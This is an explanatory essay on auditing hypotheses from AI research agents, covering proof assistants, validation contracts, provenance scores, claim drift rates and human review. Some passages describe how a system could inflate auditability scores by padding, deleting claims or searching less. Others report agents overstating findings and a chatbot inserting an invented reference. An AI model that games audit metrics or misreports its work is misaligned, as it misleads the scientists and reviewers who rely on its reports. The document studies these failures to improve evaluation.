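Mathematics allows a much stronger check. A proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle takes a theorem and a proof written in a formal language and checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Ding and colleagues call it a sound, deterministic verifier, meaning it doesn't accept invalid proofs and gives the same answer each time. The result doesn't depend on how confident the model was or how persuasively it wrote.

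In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematics manuscripts, some of them with Lean proofs. When a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a computer has already checked the whole argument for gaps, which a mathematician would otherwise have to do. The mathematician can then concentrate on what the theorem states.

Translating a claim into a formal statement still needs care. The twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Formally, for every number N there is a larger number p such that p *and* p + 2 are both prime. If a model wrote "or" instead of "and", the statement would require only that p or p + 2 is prime, which follows at once from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a short proof of this weaker statement, and the manuscript could wrongly present it as a proof of the conjecture.

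The proof in this example is correct, but the translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean is wrong. A theorem can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other, so that nothing satisfies them. A reviewer should therefore compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the manuscript. They should also confirm that the proof adds no new axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps.

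A proof assistant is of little use for compound X. It could verify a calculation in a mathematical model of how the drug spreads through the body, but experiments would have to show whether the model describes real patients.

### Checks that stop a run

Most of the checks so far can run after the agents have finished. Some systems run them earlier and start the next stage only after the work passes. XCIENTIST does this with validation contracts, each of which specifies a stage's goal, input files, required outputs, where the agent may write and the condition for finishing. One agent does the work, and a separate validator compares the outputs with the contract. If something is missing, the validator sends the work back for repair, up to a fixed number of rounds.

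To satisfy a contract, the system has to provide files from an actual run, not just a written assurance that the experiment went well. Before the main experiments, the system has to complete a short trial on the real data, and a program scans the code for links to files outside the project, which would break a later rerun. Then the system has to switch off each component of the proposed method in turn, with exactly one test per component. If it reaches the limit on attempts first, it records that as the reason for stopping and doesn't present the study as fully validated.

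In a traffic-forecasting project, XCIENTIST was supposed to add a correction to an existing model, but its first attempt replaced the model and performed worse. Later versions restored the original model. When removing one filter barely changed the forecasting error in a test, the system replaced the filter with a different component.

Contracts reduce mistakes but don't eliminate them. Across three projects, Wang and colleagues audited 122 claims that the code matched the described method. The records confirmed 114, left seven undecided and contradicted one. Wang and colleagues ran no comparison without contracts, so these figures can't show how many mismatches the contracts prevented.

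Sibyl, a pipeline that proposes hypotheses from published astronomy papers, includes a blocking check that needs fewer resources. The pipeline stores an exact quote for each claim it extracts and later generates predictions that cite the papers. When two predictions cite the same paper, a program compares what each attributes to that paper and flags any conflict.

The developer made this check mandatory after it caught a real paper cited for a finding that the paper didn't contain. The quote check and all the other checks had missed the error. For compound X, the equivalent would be two hypotheses, one citing the cell study for a fall in Z and the other citing it for a rise. At least one must be wrong, and the program can detect the conflict without opening the study.

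The check works only if at least two predictions cite the paper, and it will miss an error that both repeat. Two predictions can also cite different findings from the paper without contradicting each other. The same study could report that X lowers Z and that X damages liver cells at high doses, so the program has to look for statements that can't both be true. When it finds a contradiction, someone still has to open the paper to see which prediction is wrong.

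## How auditability is measured

An automatic check covers one reference, number or claim. To compare two research systems, an auditor has to combine the results of many checks into a score for a whole report. Rasheed and colleagues proposed four such scores along with their evidence graph. Wang and colleagues used a different score, the claim drift rate, to audit XCIENTIST.

### The four measures

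Rasheed and colleagues propose testing whether a report is auditable by giving reviewers only the report, its evidence graph and the cited sources. The system fails the test if the reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs.

Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources:

PCov = claims with a complete path / all claims.

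Provenance soundness is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. A citation counts as sound if its entailment strength ν is above a threshold τ:

PSnd = cited pairs with ν > τ / all cited pairs.

Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between the retrieved sources that the report discloses:

CTran = conflicts reported / conflicts present.

Audit effort is the average time that an expert in the field needs to verify a claim. If the expert checks n claims and spends T₁ minutes on the first, T₂ on the second and so on, then

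AEff = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) / n.

A good report scores high on the first three measures and low on audit effort.

### Scoring the compound X report

The report on compound X makes four claims, counting the hypothesis that X slows disease Y. Claims 1 and 2 can be traced to sources. Claim 3, that X reaches the affected tissue, has no source. The hypothesis depends on claim 3, so its path to sources is also incomplete. Coverage is therefore 2/4.

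The report contains three citations, with entailment strengths of 0.7 for the cell study, 0.9 for the patient study and 0.2 for the mouse study. The mouse study falls below the 0.5 threshold because it does not support a claim about patients, so soundness is 2/3. The report omits source 4, which conflicts with the cell study, so contradiction transparency is 0/1.

For audit effort, suppose an expert spends 4 minutes on claim 1, 6 on claim 2, 11 on claim 3 and 15 on the hypothesis. The average is 36/4, or 9 minutes per claim. On claim 3, the expert looked for support that the report doesn't provide and then gave up. The formula has no rule for a claim that nobody can verify. Leaving claim 3 out would lower the average to 25/3, or about 8.3 minutes, so the system would score better because it omitted a source.

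Other details need to be settled before two auditors could expect the same result. In Rasheed and colleagues' worked example, one report has a soundness of 0.25. According to a caption, this is because one of four citations is valid. According to the main text, it is because one of four claims has a complete path, which sounds more like coverage, even though the example has only three claims. The paper is a proposal without experiments, so it has no figures on how closely auditors would agree.

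### Raising the scores without better evidence

Suppose the system adds six textbook facts about disease Y to its report, each with a sound citation that takes the expert one minute to check.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | 2/4 (50%) | 8/10 (80%) |
| Provenance soundness | 2/3 (67%) | 8/9 (89%) |
| Contradiction transparency | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| Audit effort per claim | 9 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

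Three scores improve, although the hypothesis is as doubtful as before and the expert's work has increased from 36 minutes to 42. Deleting claim 3 would raise coverage even more, to 3/3, but X would still have to reach the tissue to work as the report proposes. An auditor can prevent both tricks by fixing the list of claims before scoring, starting with the hypothesis and everything it depends on.

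Soundness also depends on the threshold τ, which Rasheed and colleagues let each field choose. At τ = 0.1, the mouse study passes and the score is 3/3. At τ = 0.8, only the patient study passes. An automated entailment checker usually estimates ν, so any errors it makes carry over into the score.

A system can raise its contradiction transparency score by searching less thoroughly. If the search had missed source 4, the sources would contain no conflict and the score would be 0/0, which a program might count as perfect. To count conflicts properly, the auditor has to compare every pair of sources, which means 780 comparisons for forty papers.

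Measuring audit effort by an expert's time is expensive, so Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path instead. Claim 3 has no path, so this count would wrongly make it the easiest claim in the report to audit. A system could also lower the count by recording fewer of its reasoning steps.

Timing real people avoids this problem, but people can also finish quickly because something has persuaded them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using the source PDF alone, retrieved passages, or explanations written by a language model. The passages and explanations both saved time, so both would have scored well on a measure based only on time. But the explanations also made people rely more on the answers and catch fewer of the wrong ones.

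Time therefore needs to be reported alongside accuracy. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) reports both accuracy and reading effort. When participants saw evidence sentences in ranked order, they reached the right verdict 94% of the time after reading 2.48 sentences on average. With a selected set of sentences, they were right 74% of the time and read 3.85 on average. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of tools for verifying web agents' answers, timed only the 88 trials in which participants answered correctly, so that quick wrong answers wouldn't count as efficient. Verifying a scientific hypothesis takes longer than these tasks, but an auditor could use the same precautions.

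### The claim drift rate

Wang and colleagues ask whether a claim still matches its basis after many revisions to a project. They distinguish three relations, which the table applies to compound X.

| Relation | What has to agree | A mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to idea | The claim and the cited finding, including its conditions | A result in cultured cells becomes "X lowers Z" |
| Idea to implementation | The method that gets the credit and the method that ran | The report credits X alone, but the mice also received a second drug |
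| Experiment to claim | The conclusion and the completed tests | The report says X works by lowering Z, but nobody measured Z |

For each relation that a claim's wording requires, the auditor labels the claim as supported, drifted or unverifiable. "Drifted" means that the auditor has confirmed a mismatch. If some evidence is missing but the rest already reveals a mismatch, the claim counts as drifted. With D drifted claims, U unverifiable claims and N claims in total, the audit claim drift rate is

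CDR = (D + U) / N.

The evidence-to-idea relation gives a rate of 2/3 for the three claims under the hypothesis about X. Claim 2 is supported and claim 3 is unverifiable. Claim 1 has probably drifted, because the report omits the restriction to cultured cells. Claim 1's citation still passed the soundness test, with a strength of 0.7, so the two measures can give different results for the same sentence.

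The name "drift rate" is a little misleading, because a claim with a missing record raises the rate even though nobody has found anything wrong with the claim. Wang and colleagues advise reading D and U separately. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* uses "claim drift" more narrowly, for wording that grows stronger while the evidence stays the same, which here applies only to claim 1.

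### XCIENTIST and three other systems

Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with EvoScientist, InternAgent-1.5 and AI-Scientist-v2 on three computational tasks: memory for language-model agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve heat equations. A language model extracted the main claims each system had accepted, leaving out plans, untested hypotheses and withdrawn statements. Software then retrieved evidence for each claim within a fixed budget, and a model judged whether the evidence supported the claim. Programs checked that quoted evidence existed and did not count a report's repetition of its own claim as support. For the idea-to-implementation relation, the audit required both the code and evidence that it had run.

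XCIENTIST had the lowest claim drift rate in all nine comparisons, between 3.6% and 16.7%.

| Task and relation | XCIENTIST | EvoScientist | InternAgent-1.5 | AI-Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: evidence to idea | 11.6% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Memory: idea to implementation | 4.1% | 88.9% | 100.0% | 41.7% |
| Memory: experiment to claim | 5.8% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 10.0% |
| Traffic: evidence to idea | 16.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
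| Traffic: idea to implementation | 8.6% | 81.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Traffic: experiment to claim | 3.6% | 11.1% | 38.1% | 16.7% |
| Heat: evidence to idea | 8.3% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Heat: idea to implementation | 7.9% | 37.5% | 54.5% | 77.3% |
| Heat: experiment to claim | 7.5% | 36.8% | 50.0% | 47.6% |

The differences look smaller once we separate confirmed mismatches from missing records. In the next table, a record is one claim judged on one relation, so a claim can appear more than once.

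| System | Records | Drifted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) |

EvoScientist and XCIENTIST had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches, so missing records account for nearly all of the gap between them. Missing records also account for most of XCIENTIST's lead over the other two systems. In each of the three comparisons where XCIENTIST had a confirmed mismatch, two of its rivals had none, though they also had fewer claims that could be wrong.

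Some of the nine results are based on very few claims. AI-Scientist-v2's 10.0% rate in the memory task comes from two problem claims out of 20. If the audit had found support for one of them, the rate would have been 5.0%, below XCIENTIST's 5.8%.

The rate also counts all mismatches equally. One XCIENTIST claim counted as drifted because it reported an improvement of 1.06–1.75% when the data showed 1.05–1.76%. AI-Scientist-v2 claimed that a technique helped slightly on one heat task and harmed two others, but the recorded errors showed the reverse. A scientist could ignore the rounding error, but the reversed finding might misdirect the next experiment.

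### A wider search, and a human review

A claim may be unverifiable because it has no support or because the auditor ran out of budget before finding any. To tell these cases apart, Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra with web access to search more widely for evidence on all 198 unverifiable records.

| System | Reassessed | Supported | Drifted | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 26 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
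| EvoScientist | 56 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 65 | 46 | 10 | 9 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 51 | 28 | 16 | 7 |

Support was found for 135 of the 198 claims, so most of the missing evidence existed but was harder to find. That is a fault in auditability rather than in the claims.

The wider search also found 35 new mismatches, only one of them in XCIENTIST's records. Together with the first-stage mismatches, they bring confirmed drift to 1.1% of XCIENTIST's records, 8.1% of EvoScientist's, 14.4% of InternAgent-1.5's and 18.9% of AI-Scientist-v2's. These rates are better evidence than the original ones that XCIENTIST's claims matched their basis more often than the other systems' claims did. They still depend on one model's judgement, and that model didn't reassess the records that the first stage had labelled as supported.

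In the human review mentioned earlier, reviewers kept 14 of the 20 selected labels and changed the other six to "supported". Five of the six had been "unverifiable", and the reviewers changed them on the basis of recovered records. For an InternAgent-1.5 claim, for example, they found the records of two runs and used code hashes to confirm which implementation had produced each result. The sixth label had been "drifted" because the automated audit treated an EvoScientist sentence as a claim that an extension planned for later was already part of the design. The reviewers read the sentence as a general acknowledgement of several earlier studies.

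All six changes favoured XCIENTIST's rivals, and all five XCIENTIST records in the sample kept their labels. A selected sample of twenty records can't establish an error rate, and the reviewers could consult material that was unavailable to the automated audit. But if the same pattern held across the audit, the real gap would be smaller than the published one. Wang and colleagues did not recalculate the rates using the human labels.

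One of the five labels that stayed "unverifiable" was for an XCIENTIST claim about an earlier paper's findings. The reviewers could trace the wording to a summary in XCIENTIST's evidence graph, but the record contained no independent text from the paper. A coverage measure that did not check for such text might have counted the path as complete.

### Weaknesses in the audit's design

Wang and colleagues built XCIENTIST, defined the measure and ran the audit. Nothing suggests that they manipulated the result, and they published the counts and all 20 human decisions, which lets outsiders find the patterns above. Still, the audit may favour XCIENTIST over its rivals. XCIENTIST's records already linked the selected ideas to the experiment folders, whereas the team had to write adapters to organise the other systems' files. Well-linked files have an advantage when the search budget is fixed. Part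 of that advantage is real, because the links would also help a human reader, but the rest may only reflect how well the adapters worked.

The audit also compared the systems on different claims, since each system's rate covers only the claims it made. XCIENTIST's output provided about three times as many records as any other system's. Cautious claims are also easier to support. For example, InternAgent-1.5 stated that an effect could not yet be separated from random variation, and the audit correctly labelled this statement as supported. Such caveats are welcome, but a system could lower its drift rate by adding many of them without making its bold claims more reliable.

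The team also tested XCIENTIST only as a whole, so the low rate might come from any of its parts or simply from better file-keeping. A more convincing audit would repeat each task several times with individual parts switched off. Outside auditors would choose the claims and judge them without knowing which system made them.

### An outside audit of 135 papers

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) audited systems they had not built. They re-examined the results of *Into the Unknown*, a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to the same fifteen recent studies. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, had graded each of the 135 papers four times for integrity, completeness and scientific merit. Only 21 papers passed the integrity stage, and none passed all three stages.

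To test whether the many failures came from agents inventing results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had annotators label 256 numbers from 18 papers. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed values.

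The team therefore wrote a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the result files. To guard against lucky matches, the checker creates up to ten false versions of the number by slightly changing its last digits. It certifies the real number only if the words and labels match strongly enough and none of the false versions scores as high. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched a stored value of 0.87487 labelled as half-chain entropy, and the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify it.

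Annotators found that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified (92%) were traceable. But the checker certified only 23% of the numbers it evaluated, and 57–72% of the rest were also traceable. Perhaps two-thirds to three-quarters of all the numbers therefore had a proper source, but a coverage score based on the checker alone would have been 23%. A low score can reflect the limits of the tool, and similarly, many of the unverifiable claims from XCIENTIST and its rivals reflected the limits of the first search.

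The choice of judge matters too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubric, and it passed twice as many as the original judge had. OpenAI made the original judge, and its agents had earned 17 of the 21 original passes, so favouritism was a reasonable worry. The second judge, from a competitor, ranked the groups of agents by vendor in the same order, which is some reassurance about the ranking, although 30 papers are too few to settle it. The pass rate is harder to interpret because it can double when the judge and the software around it change.

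Coders can disagree even when they use a simple checklist instead of these scores. Ding and colleagues used one to survey 24 runnable systems, recording, for example, whether each system's developers reported a way of checking novelty (38% did). Two coders agreed less about novelty checks and the selection of results than about which files the developers had released.

### Whether better scores predict true hypotheses

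There is good evidence that fuller records help auditors find faults. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), language-model auditors looked for four kinds of fault in machine-written research. One was post-hoc selection, in which a system runs many experiments and reports only the favourable ones. The auditors did little better than chance when they had only the machine-written paper, but they were much more accurate when they also had the logs and code, because they could compare the reported findings with everything the system had tried.

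Auditability helps readers find a report's faults but doesn't necessarily reduce their number, so a report with a high score may still reach a false conclusion. Meng and colleagues provide a partial test in their audit of five systems. On a task that involved placing language models on graphics processors, the best programs from all five systems scored 26.25 or 26.26, although the share of papers that described their code correctly ranged from 3 in 15 to 14 in 15. On another task, transaction scheduling, ScientistOne had the best audit results but a lower score than three of its four rivals. The quality of a system's records was therefore a poor guide to the quality of its solutions. However, these were optimisation problems scored by a fixed program, and no such program exists for a hypothesis about a drug.

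None of these audits tested whether hypotheses with better evidence trails turn out to be true more often, and no published study seems to have done so. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* calls the assumption that they do "provenance-to-warrant drift", in which people treat well-preserved provenance as permission to make a strong claim.

For some systems, better hypotheses could even receive lower auditability scores. A system can easily reach full coverage and soundness by proposing what the literature already says. There is less to cite for a new idea, so a system's best hypothesis might score lower than another system's restatement of textbook knowledge. An auditor should therefore compare hypotheses that are about equally novel.

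To run the missing study of whether these scores predict experimental success, a laboratory could score the trails of, say, 100 hypotheses before any experiment, then test all of them regardless of score. The experimenters shouldn't see the scores, because they might test the well-documented hypotheses more carefully. If hypotheses with high coverage and soundness succeeded more often than equally novel ones with low scores, scientists would have a reason to use the scores when choosing what to test. Expense is a serious obstacle, because the laboratory would have to pay to test many hypotheses that look weak. Testing only the high-scoring hypotheses would be cheaper, but it would leave no low-scoring ones for comparison.

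## What human reviewers check, and what they miss

Until someone runs that study, a high auditability score isn't a reason to believe a hypothesis, and a scientist has to review the hypothesis itself. It makes sense to start with the questions that are quickest to answer. For compound X, a pharmacologist might need ten minutes to judge whether the idea is plausible, an afternoon to check the papers behind it, a few days to find out whether someone has proposed it before, and months to test it in mice.

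### Plausibility

Experts judge plausibility mostly from what they already know. A pharmacologist who knows that X breaks down in the blood within seconds can dismiss the hypothesis without opening a source. The evidence trail helps mainly by listing the claims separately, so the expert can see that the argument depends on X reaching the affected tissue, even if the report mentions this only in passing.

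Developers often collect such judgements as ratings. In a small 2025 Google evaluation, experts rated Co-Scientist's proposals for 11 research goals at an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The experts judged proposals rather than results, so the ratings measure how promising the ideas looked.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Ke and colleagues evaluated BioDisco by asking nine researchers in cardiovascular disease and immunology to rate hypotheses. They analysed the ratings with a Rasch model, which estimates each rater's strictness separately from the quality of the hypotheses. Suppose one rater gives hypothesis A a 3 and another gives hypothesis B a 4. If the first rater usually gives 2s and the second usually gives 5s, A may be the better hypothesis. With only nine raters, though, this correction is uncertain.

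### Support for the key claims

The evaluation of Kosmos is the best available guide to which statements a reviewer should doubt. Without seeing the cited code or papers, scientists judged 79.4% of 102 statements accurate. Mitchener and colleagues also report the share judged accurate for each type of statement, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages and the total.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
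|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

A synthesis statement interprets results and papers together. For example, "cells treated with compound X contained less Z" would be a data-analysis statement, while "X slows the disease by lowering Z" would be a synthesis statement. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does worse on synthesis statements because it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The evaluators also found that Kosmos often overstated its claims.

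The sample has only 19 syntheses, 11 of them accurate, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%. The procedure may also have slightly inflated the measured accuracy. When an evaluator was unsure because a statement was badly formed or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, but an ordinary reader would have had only the original wording.

The trail also lets a reviewer check how the system arrived at a result. In one run, Kosmos investigated how a genetic variant protects against type 2 diabetes. It searched several databases to see whether any of 12 proteins whose binding to DNA the variant might disrupt regulate the five nearby genes. One protein, ATF3, gave a significant match (p = 0.042), and Kosmos built its explanation around ATF3 and the gene SSR1. If the search amounted to 12 independent tests with no real effect in any of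 them, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 46%.

A reviewer who saw only the p-value for the selected result wouldn't know to ask whether it had been corrected for the other tests. Mitchener and colleagues found independent support in other datasets for the link between SSR1 and diabetes, but not for the role of ATF3. That role is the weakest part of the explanation, and a reviewer with limited time should check it first.

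### Novelty

A hypothesis can be new even when all its parts are old. Robin, for example, proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. laSexta's *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios*, a Spanish news report, explains that Japan had approved the drug for glaucoma and that nobody had proposed it for this disease. But ripasudil blocks the same enzyme, ROCK, as Robin's earlier candidate Y-27632, which already had some published support. Only the pairing of this drug with this disease was new, which can still be useful because doctors already have experience with an approved drug.

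The trail shows which papers the agents retrieved, but it can't establish that an idea is new, because the search may have missed the paper that first proposed it. A model can also reproduce an idea it learned in training, in which case the trail contains no source for it. A reviewer could mistake the missing source for a sign of originality. The only remedy is a separate search, preferably by someone who knows the field's older vocabulary.

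In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 machine-written research documents. The experts found that 12 of the 50 either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, without acknowledgement. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed these cases. Automatic plagiarism detectors performed poorly, probably because the documents copied ideas more than wording.

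Some of the copied material had already passed several filters and a review by experts. Those experts may have missed it because of what they were asked to do. Experts can rate a proposal's novelty from memory, but they have to search the literature to name its closest predecessor. Being asked to name one could also lead them to see a resemblance in any paper on the same topic. The 24% doesn't show that agents copy more than people do, which would require an equally thorough search for the sources of human proposals. The documents also came from models that are now old.

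### Where the idea came from

The origin of a hypothesis doesn't affect whether it is true, but it matters for assigning credit. It also matters when people treat agreement between an AI system and a laboratory as evidence of what the system can do.

Co-Scientist's best-known result is an example of such agreement. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. Each piece builds its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. The team had found, but not yet published, that the pieces can use tails from different kinds of phage. When they gave Co-Scientist the question, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. laSexta's report on the *Nature* paper describes this as the system independently reproducing an unpublished hypothesis.

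*New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the material supplied to Co-Scientist included the team's 2023 paper, which described these pieces of DNA stealing phage tails. At that time the researchers thought the pieces took tails only from phages in the same cell. Co-Scientist may have found the answer by overlooking this supposed limit. Penadés replied that the necessary facts had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

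Both accounts can be true, and both make the result less impressive than if Co-Scientist had reached the hypothesis without earlier work pointing to it. Even so, many scientists want a system that can combine scattered facts. Running Co-Scientist without the 2023 paper would help to show how much the paper contributed. If the system still ranked the hypothesis first, the paper would have been less important than the critics suppose.

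Part of an idea can also come from unpublished work. Suppose a research group that has studied an enzyme system for years describes its unpublished findings to a model while asking for help. The model's developer later announces that the model helped discover the system. The announcement could be accurate, because the model may have added to what the group knew. But the group deserves credit for any of its findings that shaped the result.

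An evidence graph built only from papers couldn't show who contributed what. The record would also have to include what people typed or uploaded, with dates, so that a reviewer could compare each finding the group supplied with what the model wrote afterwards. Such records may contain confidential work, so an independent person might have to examine them for both sides.

Even an ordinary research goal can contain part of the answer. Kosmos reproduced an unpublished finding about how cooling protects the brains of mice, and nine of its top 15 metabolites matched those of the original analysis. But the scientists had asked it to identify the metabolic adaptations that enable this protection, so Kosmos didn't have to work out that metabolism was involved.

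BioDisco's developers controlled for origin differently, by hiding all papers published after a certain date and checking whether the system could predict later findings. Its hypotheses had a median similarity of 0.68 to the real later ones, compared with 0.34 between unrelated real hypotheses. This test is easy to pass, because any text on the right topic would resemble the later hypothesis more than an unrelated one does. In a stricter test, BioDisco had to classify relationships, such as those between a gene and a disease, as positive or negative, and it was right in 82–90% of cases.

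### Whether the planned test could decide the question

Measuring Z in more cultured cells would be cheap, but no result would settle whether compound X helps patients. Giving X to mice would be a better test. To find out whether X works *by* lowering Z, the laboratory could add a group of mice that receive X while something else keeps their Z high. If those mice improve just as much, the proposed explanation is wrong. Before anyone runs the test, the trail should record which result would count against the hypothesis, because people can explain away almost any result afterwards.

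An experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, shows agents' weaknesses in this part of research most clearly. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a tabular model. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

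The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1. In the tables project, the agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". In the personas project, the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied, so the results might not hold for other traits.

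The agents' records were fairly good. A single script could reproduce all the results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. A reviewer could therefore easily trace what the agents had done, but the experiments were too limited to answer the questions.

Before submitting, the agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the same faults. For instance, one objected that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish a general negative. But the AI reviewers listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The human reviewers were better at recognising which faults were fatal. Since both papers were poor, we can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

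Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an agent had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsh on a different approach, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. A second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar faults, so the faults don't seem specific to one model, though stronger models have appeared since.

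### What the laboratory tests showed

Several drugs that the AI system Co-Scientist suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia were active against cancer cell lines. According to Nature Asia, the system's developers cautioned that only rigorous preclinical and clinical work could validate the drugs as treatments. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail later because they don't work in the body or they harm healthy cells.

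Robin's proposal for macular degeneration has a similar gap. In the assays, retinal cells treated with ripasudil engulfed more debris, although Finch's analysis and the human one differed on the size of the increase. Robin then suggested RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity, and the results pointed to possible mechanisms and new drug targets. The assays support the claim that ripasudil increases debris uptake in these cells, but the drug can slow blindness only if poor uptake is an important cause of the disease and enough of the drug reaches the retina. If a reviewer marked Robin's hypothesis as "confirmed in the laboratory", a reader could easily miss both conditions.

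Kosmos proposed that certain neurons lose proteins called flippases with age, and that a molecule that prompts immune cells to eat them then appears on their surface. Mitchener and colleagues found the same changes in gene activity, though smaller, in another group's mouse data, and a comparable trend in people with early Alzheimer's disease. Independent data like these make a fluke less likely, but they don't establish that losing flippases harms the neurons. That would require an experiment that changes flippase levels and follows the neurons. The team also had its own data-analysis agent repeat the analysis several times, which is weaker evidence because the same agent could repeat the same mistake.

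Experiments can go wrong too. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether it had correctly identified what it made. The evidence trail for an experiment therefore needs the raw measurements as well as the conclusion.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several systems, but that evidence for the whole cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive and give only partial answers, so teams can run few of them. A reviewer should therefore ask how many hypotheses the laboratory tested. Three successes would be remarkable out of five tests but might be no better than an expert's guesses out of fifty. Zitnik suggests having scientists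 choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis that led to it. A reviewer could count the tested hypotheses from such a record if it included the failures.

### How reviewers are misled

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people reported more trust in a commercial chatbot's answers when the answers had citations, whether the citations were relevant or random. Each answer had no citations, one or five. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust, perhaps because of what they found or because they were more suspicious from the start. The experiment measured what people said about ordinary answers. A specialist reviewing a hypothesis may be more careful, but specialists also skim reference lists in fields they don't know well.

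Fluent explanations have a related effect. In the earlier experiment, people who read a model's explanation caught fewer of its wrong answers. Lotz and Wenzel point to "automation complacency", the tendency to confirm an automated system's decisions instead of questioning them. Bad writing can also make faults harder to find. The agents' papers in the evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues were so dense and full of caveats that the graders struggled to tell what mattered, and a less determined reviewer might have given up before finding the real faults.

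The amount of material also limits what reviewers can check. An average Kosmos run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At 15 minutes per paper, the time Mitchener and colleagues assume for an expert, reading the papers alone would take 375 hours. Lotz and Wenzel point out that a ten-minute search with an agent may return 10 to 50 references, which the scientist no longer has to select but still has to read. They think summaries and exact quotes can speed up the selection but not replace the reading.

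People who know about these problems can still miss them. Maxim Topaz, who later led the audit of invented references in biomedical papers, described his mistake to the journalist Lin Zichen (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"). He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal, and he checked every citation because he knew that such tools invent references. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor queried an invented reference that the chatbot had inserted and Topaz had missed.

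It's unclear from his account whether the reference was already there when he checked or the tool added it in a later revision. In either case, the author can take the precaution of comparing the final reference list with the last one they verified and opening any reference that has changed.

Formal peer review is a less dependable safeguard than the case of Topaz's editor suggests. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only those that are accepted. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a system does good research.

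### All the claims, a random sample, or the ones that matter most

A Kosmos run produces three or four accounts of discoveries with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. At nine minutes per claim, the average in the earlier compound X example, checking them all would take 11 to 15 hours, which is more time than most reviewers have for one report.

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, and the hypothesis depends on five of them. Ten of the 100 are unsupported, including one of those five. Suppose also that the reviewer recognises every unsupported claim they check.

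| Claims checked | Time | Chance of finding the unsupported key claim | Unsupported claims found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 15 hours | 100% | 10 |
| 10 at random | 1.5 hours | 10% | 1 |
| The 5 key claims | 45 minutes | 100% | 1 |
| The 5 key claims and 5 others at random | 1.5 hours | 100% | about 1.5 |

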